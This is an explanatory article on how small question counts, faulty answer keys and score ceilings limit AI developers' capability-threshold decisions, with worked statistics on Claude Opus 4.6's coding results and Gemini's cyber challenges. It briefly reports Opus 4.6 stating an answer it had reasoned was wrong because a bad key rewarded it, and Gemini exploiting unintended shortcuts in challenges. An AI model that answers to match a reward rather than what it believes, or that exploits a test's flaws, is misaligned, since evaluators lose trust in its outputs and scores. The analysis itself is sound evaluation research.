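# How question counts, wrong answer keys and score ceilings limit AI capability threshold decisions

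## What a capability threshold asks of a test

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, named in an AI developer's safety framework, that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Typical examples are the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, or to break into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Developers judge whether a model has crossed a threshold partly from its test scores, and this judgment is called the trigger decision. Many of these tests are short, some have wrong answers in their answer keys, and strong models now score near the top of many of them. Developers can largely calculate how much a trigger decision can rely on such a test, and most of the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

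Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar documents within months. These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but California and the European Union now write them into law. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve of them. They say the core of a sound framework is a rule that if a measurable proxy for risk reaches a set level, the company must meet a matching level of safeguards.

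### From threshold to trigger decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology when it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered them. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

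Before release, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every model that the framework covers. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance (in plainer terms, a cut score). A model that reaches this score may have reached the capability threshold. The results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies, outside evaluators, or human experts who try to get dangerous help from the model. The panel then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides what to do.

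Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar process. Specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, a separate team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a margin by setting "alert thresholds" meant to trigger before a model reaches the dangerous level. An alert leads to a closer assessment, and if the model turns out to be far from danger, Google may move the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards.

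The details change often. Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version in February 2026, and by July it had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was redrafting its framework too.

A score does not decide the outcome alone in any of these three procedures, because a cut score is a number on one test, while a capability threshold is a claim about what could happen in the world. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for instance, was the ability to fully replace a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Nobody can put a year of such work into a test, so the company measured shorter tasks and reasoned from those. Evaluators first infer from a handful of tasks how good the model is at tasks of that kind, and then infer from that skill how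 much danger the model poses. Statistics can help only with the first inference. On the second, Anthropic acknowledges that in biology it has a limited understanding of who the attackers would be and of how to map a model's capabilities to real-world risk. Vague thresholds make the second inference even harder. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and found thresholds that rest on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition attached.

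A precise measurement can still be a distant proxy for capability. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested that the whole industry adopt shared thresholds and that developers measure them partly by perplexity, a gauge of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. A developer can compute perplexity over as much text as it likes, so the sample need not be small. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

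### Rule-out and rule-in tests

What a score can show also depends on whether the test is meant to rule a capability out or in. Anthropic sorts its tests into these two categories. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model is below a capability threshold, because any model over the threshold should be able to do the tasks. A rule-in test is harder, and a high score on it is evidence that the model has reached the threshold.

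Passing a rule-out test does not by itself show that a model has a dangerous capability. It only removes the argument that the model was too weak to worry about. Designing a computer chip, for example, requires being able to read a circuit diagram, but most people who can read one cannot design a chip. At Anthropic, even a pass on a rule-in test does not decide the matter, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer consider it along with everything else.

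Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, which becomes a problem as models improve. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoffs Anthropic had set for a simple rule-out in AI research, and had largely saturated the company's automated biology tests for the higher of two thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls this position the "zone of ambiguity". Models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that risk is high.

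### How precise a score is

An item is one separately scored question or task. A model's score is usually the plain average of its item scores. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, that average is the share of items the model gets right. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats the items as a sample from an imaginary "question universe" of similar ones. The aim is to estimate the share of that universe the model would get right, and the standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and that share.

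Call the ideal share *p* and the number of items *n*. A single item that scores 1 or 0 has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent items divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is its square root:

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The value is largest at *p* = 0.5. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

| Items | Standard error at *p* = 0.5 | 95% interval around a score of 50% |
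|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14 points | 22% to 78% |
| 45 | 7.5 points | 35% to 65% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 43% to 57% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47% to 53% |

A test's resolution is the smallest difference in ability that evaluators can reliably detect with it at a given level of ability. Resolution depends largely on the number of items, and halving the standard error takes four times as many. With 12 items, evaluators will usually be unable to distinguish a model that would solve 65% of all such tasks from one that would solve 35%.

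The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. Ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about ten passages. Anthropic found that accounting for such clusters more than tripled the standard error on some popular tests.

Repeated attempts at the same items are no substitute for more items either, because they average out chance variation in the model's performance on each item but not the variation that comes from the choice of items. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 fifteen times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and reported an average of 65.4%. If those 1,335 attempts were independent items, the standard error would be 1.3 points. With only 89 distinct tasks, the true standard error could be as high as 5 points, and it is closer to 5 the more tasks the model either always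 or never solves.

Comparing two models removes some of the error in their scores, because strong models tend to fail the same items and the effect of that shared difficulty cancels out. A trigger decision compares one model with a fixed threshold, so this error remains.

### Three faults in one small test

A hypothetical test shows how too few questions, wrong answer keys and a low score ceiling each cause a different problem. Suppose a developer writes 20 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in a small program, and sets the cut score at 14 out of 20, or 70%. Suppose also that this cut score is correct, so a model that could solve 70% of an unlimited supply of such tasks is at the capability threshold.

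A shortage of items can by itself cause errors in both directions. A model that would solve 60% of an unlimited supply of items is below the threshold, but on a 20-item test the standard error is 11 points, and the model has a one-in-four chance of getting 14 or more right, which is enough to pass. A model that would solve 80% is above the threshold but still has about a 9% chance of failing. With 2,000 items, the standard error drops to about 1 point and both errors become very unlikely.

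A label error is a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a faulty grader that marks correct work wrong or wrong work correct. Anthropic found one in the training data of Claude Opus 4.6, in a geometry problem where the correct answer was 24 but the key gave 48. Training had rewarded the model for answering 48, and in its written reasoning the model repeatedly worked out 24 before answering 48. In a test, the same key would mark a correct answer wrong.

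If 4 of the 20 invented tasks have graders that reject every correct solution, the effective ceiling, which is the highest score a fully capable and honest solver can get, falls to 16 out of 20, or 80%. The model that solves 80% of sound tasks now scores 64% on average, below the cut score even though its capability is above the threshold. Writing 2,000 tasks with the same share of bad graders does not help. The expected score is still 64%, with a standard error of about 1 point, so the developer would be nearly certain of the wrong answer. If the four bad graders instead accepted anything, they would raise the 60% model's average score to 68%, close to a false alarm.

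With the graders repaired, two much stronger models take the test, and both solve all 20 tasks. Only one of them could also take over a company's network in a week-long operation, but no task on the test is hard enough to show that difference. The test is saturated, meaning that models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Another 2,000 tasks of the same difficulty would measure more precisely how rarely each model slips on small programs, but only harder tasks would show which one could take over the network. Item response theory formalizes this with a family of statistical models that place the difficulty of test items and the ability of AI models on one scale.

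The standard error formula is misleading here because it gives zero for a score of 20 out of 20, which implies that the score has no uncertainty. A model that solves only 86% of such tasks still has a 5% chance of solving all 20.

### Two ways to get the decision wrong

A developer can declare too early that a model has crossed a threshold, or it can miss a real crossing. OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall". High precision means that few flagged models are harmless, and high recall means that the tests miss few dangerous models.

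An early declaration delays a developer's work and costs it money. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed its work on the model and faced a possible delay to the release. Less than four weeks later, with more evidence, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, so the caution was justified. If the evidence had shown that Astra fell below the threshold, OpenAI would have lost some weeks to its competitors and could then have relaxed the controls.

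A missed crossing may allow no such correction. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Stelling and colleagues point out that irreversible harm leaves little chance to learn from the mistake. They also want safety margins in thresholds because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Anthropic has likewise added safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. It has also identified a less obvious drawback of doing so, which is that a company that is itself unsure has a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

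Lowering the cut score makes misses less likely but false alarms more likely, and only a more precise test reduces both. In the invented test with sound graders, lowering it from 14 to 12 correct answers cuts the chance of missing the 80% model from 9% to 1%, but raises the chance of wrongly flagging the 60% model from 25% to 60%.

### Why the tests are small

If more items would help, writing them is easy for school-level questions but hard for dangerous abilities, partly because few people have the expertise. OpenAI's biology tests, for example, cover five stages of creating a biological threat, including troubleshooting laboratory work, so specialists have to write them. Someone equally qualified should then check the answers.

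Tests also take more time and work as their items come closer to the capability the threshold describes. A multiple-choice question takes minutes to answer, whereas a realistic research task may take a skilled person days, and someone has to build it, try it out on people and grade the result. Trials with human participants are slower still. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial in biology and found the results ambiguous, in part because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

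Some test items are dangerous to write down, because a good question about a difficult step in making a weapon, together with its full answer, is part of the instructions for making one. Much of the necessary nuclear knowledge is classified, and OpenAI holds that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. For nuclear evaluations, Anthropic relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs them and shares only high-level metrics and guidance. This secrecy keeps the tests from people who might misuse them, but it also means that very few people can notice a wrong answer in the key.

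## Forty-five coding tasks and a 50% line: Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 45 hard programming tasks. The threshold was 50%, or 22.5 tasks, and the model solved 21.24 on average, 1.26 short. That gap is small enough that a different set of 45 tasks could easily have put the score above the threshold.

### The test and what depended on it

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a hand-checked version of an older test and linked it to the company's Preparedness Framework, which then counted autonomous programming towards one of its risk levels. For each task, the model gets the bug report and the relevant code, and writes a fix. The fix must then pass unit tests, which are short programs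 that check whether code behaves as intended.

Anthropic kept the 45 valid tasks with an estimated working time of more than an hour for a software engineer, and set the cut score for an average over ten trials. (Ten complete trials of 45 tasks would give an average with one decimal place, so 21.24 suggests that the number of runs differed a little from the plan. The difference is too small to affect the calculations below.)

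The cut score was for a checkpoint set below Anthropic's capability threshold for AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, defines the checkpoint as the ability to perform "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" autonomously. Once a model reaches it, the company has to share an update, begin testing for the full threshold, and have met or nearly met the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's files from theft by criminals and most other attackers. Anthropic had already done all of this before it released Opus 4.6, so a score of 23 would have triggered no new safeguards, and the release did not depend on the test. For the full threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of sixteen staff.

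Under Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own were a threshold that would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this threshold to a checkpoint, saying that such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, would not need ASL-3 protection. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called this a downgrade and complained that the company had not explained it. The policy's changelog gives the conclusion but not the analysis behind it.

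### How far off the score could be

The score is 21.24 out of 45, or 47.2%. If the 45 tasks are independent, the standard error from item sampling is at most

√(0.472 × 0.528 / 45) = 0.074

or 7.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about 33% to 62%, and the 50% line is well inside it. The gap between the score and the line is 2.8 points, less than half a standard error.

With a standard error this large, a model that could solve exactly half of all tasks of this kind would score 47.2% or lower about 35% of the time. A model that could solve 55% would score that low about 15% of the time, and one that could solve 60% about 4% of the time. So the result is decent evidence that Opus 4.6 was not far above the line, but very weak evidence that it was not slightly above. If Anthropic had replaced two tasks that the model never solves with two that it always solves, the average would have been 23.24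 tasks, which is above the line.

The system card gives no standard error for this result. Arawjo (2026) says in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI companies print error bars, they mostly draw them one standard error long on each side. Here such a bar would run from 40% to 55%. Bars of that length contain the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume they almost always do. Arawjo also warns that multiplying the standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% confidence interval works poorly below about 30 items, so tests with a dozen tasks need exact methods.

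### What ten trials per task can fix

The standard error of 7.4 points is a maximum because each task had ten trials, and repeats remove some of the error. How much they remove depends on where the error comes from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind Anthropic's statistical guidance, splits the score on each item into two parts. One part, *x*, is the share of attempts that the model would get right if it tried the item forever. The other is random and changes from one attempt to the next. If a test has *n* independent items and the model attempts each one *K* times, the variance of the average score is

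( Var(*x*) + σ²/*K* ) / *n*

Here Var(*x*) measures how much the model's success rate differs between items, and σ² is the average variance of a single attempt. More attempts per item shrink only the second term, but more items shrink both.

Two hypothetical models show the range. Both average 50% on tasks of this kind and are tested on 45 of them. The first solves a given task either every time or never, so all the error in its score comes from the choice of tasks. The second has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100% across tasks, an example Miller also uses.

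| Attempts per task | Standard error, always-or-never model | Standard error, evenly spread model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 2 | 7.5 points | 6.1 points |
| 10 | 7.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Unlimited | 7.5 points | 4.3 points |

Opus 4.6 probably falls somewhere between the two. With the second model's standard error, its 95% interval would run from 38% to 56%. The smallest mathematically possible error, 2.4 points, would require Opus 4.6 to have the same 47.2% chance of success on every task, and even then the interval would reach 52%. The system card does not give success rates for individual tasks, but the interval includes 50% whatever they were.

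The ten trials were still worth running because averaging them reduces run-to-run noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points. This noise is larger on 45 tasks than on SWE-bench Verified's 500. If Opus 4.6 varied as much on each task as those models did, a single run would have about 5 points of noise, and an average of ten runs about 1.6.

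Some of this noise remained even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word. Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute for repeated runs. In his example, a model answers true/false questions, and its success rates are evenly spread. At temperature zero, it always gets right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong a question it used to get right 40% of the time. The run-to-run noise disappears, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This change turns the second model in the table into the first.

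### Are the 45 tasks the standard or a sample?

The calculation so far treats the 45 tasks as a sample from a larger class. Someone could object that Anthropic's rule is about these particular tasks, so the model's average of less than 50% on them is enough to decide whether it reached the line.

Both readings are legitimate ways to use a test, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has names for them. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on the statistics of AI testing, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the exact questions in a test and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the broader set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because it must account for the choice of questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST lets evaluators choose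 between the two measures but wants them to state their choice.

If the threshold applies only to these 45 tasks, the only sampling error is run-to-run noise, which is at most 2.4 points. The model scored 2.8 points below 50%, so its long-run average on these tasks is probably below the line, but this is not certain. If the tasks represent a wider class of work, the larger error applies, because it also includes the error from sampling tasks.

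The policy's wording supports the second reading. It defines the checkpoint by "a wide range" of tasks, and an appendix describes these as advanced work that could be a precursor to self-replication or automated AI research. Neither passage mentions SWE-bench. Anthropic also requires tests that give "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills", and a skill covers more than the tasks used to measure it. The system card states the target as reliably completing a majority of the tasks that would take an entry-level Anthropic engineer 2 to 8 hours. The "question universe" in Anthropic's statistical guidance also supports this reading.

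Nobody could reinterpret a fixed standard after seeing the result. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in October 2024 because they can miss new risks or be stricter than the real concern warrants. It now has to argue more generally that a model is far enough from a threshold. The LessWrong commenter objected to this change as well, because it left practically nothing predefined. The objection has merit, but it also confirms that the 45 tasks did not define the checkpoint.

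A stronger objection to the interval is that these tasks are all the valid tasks of more than an hour in SWE-bench Verified, rather than a random sample. The interval accounts only for chance variation in drawing tasks from a pool of similar ones, not for any systematic difference between those tasks and the work the policy describes. *DeltaSelect* (2026), which presents a method for comparing coding agents on a fixed set of tasks, makes the same point about its own scores. They can be used to compare two agents on those tasks, but not to measure software engineering ability in general.

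A task that takes just over an hour is shorter than the checkpoint's 2 to 8 hours, so a model might clear the 50% line without having reached the checkpoint. This is acceptable in an early-warning test, which is how the policy describes its evaluations. But OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some of the benchmark's graders reject correct fixes, which would lower scores. All the tasks come from Python projects, and nobody knows whether that raises or lowers scores.

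An average also cannot show whether a model completes tasks "reliably". A model that always solves 23 of the tasks and never solves the other 22 would score 51%, while one that solves each task in half of its attempts would score 50% and complete none of them reliably. For this reason, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends also reporting the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and the chance that all of them do.

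On the sample reading, a score just below the line is not enough to rule out the ability. Under the policy, if Anthropic cannot show that a model is unlikely to reach a capability threshold, it must act as though the model had passed it. Applied to this test, that principle would require a score so low that a model exactly at the line would rarely get it. If "rarely" means 5% of the time, the score has to be 1.645 standard errors below 50%, which on 45 tasks is about 38%, or 17 tasks solved. With the smaller standard error of the evenly spread model, the limit is 19 tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24, which is above both limits.

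### How many tasks would settle it

The same reasoning shows how many tasks a test needs. Suppose a developer accepts a 5% risk of clearing a model that is exactly at the line. Its score must then be at least 1.645 standard errors below 50%. Suppose the developer also wants an 80% chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is below the line by some margin δ. (Statisticians call this chance the power of the test.) That model's scores centre on 50% − δ, and 80% of them fall below a point 0.842 standard errors above the centre. To satisfy both conditions, the margin has to span both distances:

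δ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(0.25 / *n*)

Solving for the number of tasks gives

*n* = 2.487² × 0.25 / δ² ≈ 1.55 / δ²

The 0.25 is the variance of a single task at a 50% success rate, which is correct for a model that either always or never solves a given task. For the model whose success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, the variance falls to 0.10 with ten attempts per task.

| Margin below the line | Tasks needed, always-or-never model | Tasks needed, evenly spread model, ten attempts |
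|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 62 |
| 5 points | 620 | 250 |
| 2.8 points | 2,000 | 790 |

The formula can also give the margin for a fixed number of tasks. With 45 tasks, that margin is about 18 percentage points below the 50% line in the first case and 12 in the second. To have an 80% chance of a clear rule-out, a model would therefore need a true success rate of no more than about 32%, or 38% on the more favourable assumption.

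A developer should choose the margin in advance, by judging how much difference in ability matters, rather than plan a test around the 2.8-point gap that happened to appear. Anthropic's policy did not specify a margin. An earlier version required a fixed buffer between current models and a threshold, but Anthropic dropped that requirement in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Even a fairly coarse margin of 10 points requires, in the worst case, more than three times as many tasks as Anthropic had. The 2,000 tasks needed for the smallest margin are four times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains, and most of its tasks are too easy for this purpose.

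### Tasks that come in groups

These totals assume that the tasks are independent. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from only 12 code repositories, according to Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*. A model that knows one project well is likely to do better on all of that project's tasks.

To correct for this, Miller adds a term to the variance for every pair of items in the same group. The term is the product of the two items' differences from the average score, so it is positive when both scores are above average or both are below. If the model always gets the items in a group all right or all wrong, the group counts as one item. If the items' scores are unrelated, the extra terms cancel out and the ordinary formula holds.

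Miller found that the correction raised the standard error by only 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, but nearly doubled it on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in each of ten languages.

Calculating the correction for the 45 tasks requires the result on each task. Without those results, the correction can only be estimated using assumptions. If the tasks were spread evenly over the 12 repositories, and scores on tasks from the same repository had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (3.75 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.55. The standard error would rise from 7.4 to 9.3 points, and the 95% interval would run from 29% to 65%. An uneven spread would widen the interval further.

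### Comparing Opus 4.6 with its predecessor

Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.6 performed about as well on the 45 tasks as Claude Opus 4.5. A claim about two models allows a more precise method. Since both attempted the same tasks, an evaluator can cancel much of their shared difficulty by subtracting one score from the other task by task and working with the differences. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores, the standard error of the difference is

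√( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 *r* SE₁ SE₂ )

On popular tests, Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for pairs of frontier models. If both models have a standard error of 7.4 points, the standard error of the difference is 10.5 points without pairing and between 5.7 and 8.8 points with it. Even at 5.7 points, the 95% interval extends 11 points on each side, so two models with "similar performance" on 45 tasks could really differ by up to five tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to keep both systems' scores on every task and to report the correlation, because readers can't calculate it from the two averages.

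To plan such a comparison, Miller gives a sample-size formula much like the one above, but it uses the variance of the paired differences and counts a difference in either direction. In his worked example, a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models, so he recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests. The formula is sound, but the example mistakenly uses a paired variance of 1/9. Two models with a variance of 1/12 each and a correlation of 0.5 have a paired variance of 1/12, which gives about 730 questions.

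*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measured how much of the error comes from items and how much from runs for many pairs of models, and found that run-to-run noise is usually the larger part in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, pairing combined with averaging over runs cuts the standard error from about 4 points to between 1 and 2. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point improvement on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These figures match a calculation that assumes run-to-run noise of 1.5 points and leaves out error from the choice of tasks.

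Repeating the runs is useful for comparing two models, but this doesn't carry over to a 50% threshold. The threshold has no scores on individual tasks to subtract from the model's, so the error from the choice of tasks remains in full.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full version of the NIST guidance, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) try to get more information from the test items. They fit generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to item response theory, to all the results together. With data from 22 models on three tests, this often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than plain averaging. The method requires more assumptions about how difficulty and ability behave, but it offers some ways to check them.

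Most of these methods are now easy to apply. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, runs each task three times and averages the results before calculating an interval across tasks. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, handles grouped items and sample sizes, and corrects for the number of comparisons an evaluator makes. A similar problem arises when a developer tests many versions of one model. Anthropic tests several snapshots taken during training and, in many of its dangerous-capability tests, uses the highest-scoring one. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. In a rule-out test, this errs on the side of caution because it makes a false alarm more likely and a miss less likely.

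Few evaluators use the methods consistently. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review for a 2026 machine-learning conference, calls their adoption uneven, and Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of 445 papers on AI tests ran any statistical test. Published error bars may also be too short. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true standard errors roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

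## A dozen cyber challenges, from none solved to all solved

Anthropic's score on 45 tasks could have been off by 15 points in either direction. Google DeepMind judges its models' hacking ability on far fewer. In November 2025, its Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on one test and none of 13 on a harder one. The company concluded that the model had passed an early warning level but had not reached the capability threshold. The margin of error for scores this close to 0% or 100% has to be calculated differently than for a score near 50%. If a model solves every challenge, no margin of error can show how far its ability exceeds the test.

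### The key skills benchmark and its alert

Google's first capability threshold for cyber is Cyber Uplift Level 1. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a model reaches it when it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. To make this testable, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The "key skills" benchmark tests the abilities those attacks required, including gathering information, building and using tools, and staying hidden.

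The first version has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and each covers a single difficult step. They are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text from a practice system. Google DeepMind expected these to become too easy for models, so it worked with the same outside company on a second version. Each of the 13 challenges in that version simulates a complete attack, and the model has to finish every stage.

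The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and two of them, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think, had already set off the alert. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The report does not specify how many challenges a model must solve to trigger the alert, so outsiders cannot tell how far above that number either result was. Cybersecurity experts then reviewed the results and decided Gemini 3 Pro was below the capability threshold, partly because it had solved none of the 13 end-to-end challenges. Google DeepMind described those results as preliminary.

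A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it solves the challenge at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁷⁵

This probability is 53% for a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts, and 95% for one that succeeds in 4%. The rule makes sense for an attacker who can easily keep trying. But a score of 11 out of 12 shows only that Gemini 3 Pro can succeed at such tasks, not that it usually does.

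On two of the 11 challenges, the model found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts and counted both challenges as solved, because they judged that the shortcuts made the work only slightly easier and that the model could probably have managed without them. Counting them is the cautious choice because the test is meant to warn of danger.

The rise from 6 to 11 is not conclusive evidence that the newer model is more capable. Gemini 3 Pro had extra tools, including web search, and Google DeepMind warns that the results are not strictly comparable across models. Even on equal terms, the net gain was only five challenges. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro solved the same six and five more. If the two models were equally able, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of those five, and the chance that the newer model solved them all would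 be 1 in 32.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

The later results come with fewer numbers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, reports that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and also reached the alert threshold, but stayed below the capability threshold. Google DeepMind did extra testing because earlier models had reached the alert threshold, and found no sign of greater ability when the model ran in Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation on each problem. The card doesn't give the number of challenges solved, so outsiders can't calculate an interval or tell whether the model solved any of the end-to-end challenges.

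By October 2026 the conclusion had changed. In the summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" Cyber Uplift Level 1. "Unmitigated" means without Google's added safeguards. The wording is weaker than it first appears, because the alert was already supposed to detect a model "approaching" the threshold. The Gemini 3 Pro report's category for unresolved cases was "cannot rule out being at" the threshold.

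Google nevertheless released Argon in stages. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that a group of trusted cyber defenders got the model first, without cyber guardrails. Google planned to strengthen its safeguards before opening the model to developers and consumers.

thezvi complains that many scores in the Argon report come with no way to tell what they mean, and that developers increasingly run a range of tests and then make an overall judgment. He considers the decisions reasonable so far, but thinks the approach fails if a company's leaders care only about appearing safe. For cyber, a published count and a published alert level would let outsiders check at least part of that judgment.

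### Intervals for 11 of 12 and 0 of 13

For a score of 11 out of 12, the standard error formula used for the 45 coding tasks gives 8 percentage points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from 76% to 107%, above the maximum possible score of 100%. For 0 out of 13, as for a perfect score, the interval has no width.

The formula fails because it relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. When a dozen results average close to one end of the scale, the possible scores bunch up at that end and the curve is lopsided. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the usual method for tests with thousands of questions, but found that with fewer than a few hundred it usually makes error bars much too short.

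A model that would solve 90% of all such challenges has a 28% chance of solving 12 out of 12. When it does, the usual 95% interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true value. The interval therefore misses at least 28% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

Exact intervals avoid the bell curve. They use the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of every possible count for any true success rate, and they keep all the rates that the result does not make implausible. For 11 out of 12, the lower end is the rate at which a model would solve 11 or more only 2.5% of the time, which is 62%. At the upper end, 99.8%, a model would solve 11 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. After 13 failures the true rate cannot be lower than the score, so the whole 5% goes on the upper side. The limit is the rate *p* at which 13 failures in a row have a 5% chance:

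(1 − *p*)¹³ = 0.05, so *p* = 21%

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian methods. These start with a prior, a statement of how plausible each success rate was before the test, and update it with the results. If every rate was equally plausible at first, the updated belief after *s* successes in *n* challenges follows a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *n* − *s* + 1. A spreadsheet can calculate the range that contains 95% of the probability.

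| Result | Usual interval | Exact interval | Bayesian interval, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 12 | 22% to 78% | 21% to 79% | 25% to 75% |
| 11 of 12 | 76% to 107% | 62% to 99.8% | 64% to 98% |
| 0 of 13 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 21% | 0% to 19% |
| 40 of 40 | 100% to 100% | 93% to 100% | 93% to 100% |

The exact and Bayesian intervals nearly agree here, but the choice of prior can matter with so few results. Some evaluators might start out expecting a success rate of about 10%, as firmly as if they had already seen eight failures. After 13 more failures, they would put the upper limit at 13% instead of 19%. Evaluators should therefore choose the prior before the test and publish it.

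Twelve challenges may be enough for the alert. If Google DeepMind had set the level at half of all such challenges, a score of 11 out of 12 would clear it, since the lower end of the interval is 62%. A score of 6 out of 12 would not have settled whether the model had reached that level. Without the two shortcuts, however, the score is 9 out of 12, with an exact interval from 43% to 95%, so a true solve rate of half can no longer be ruled out.

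### How much thirteen failures can rule out

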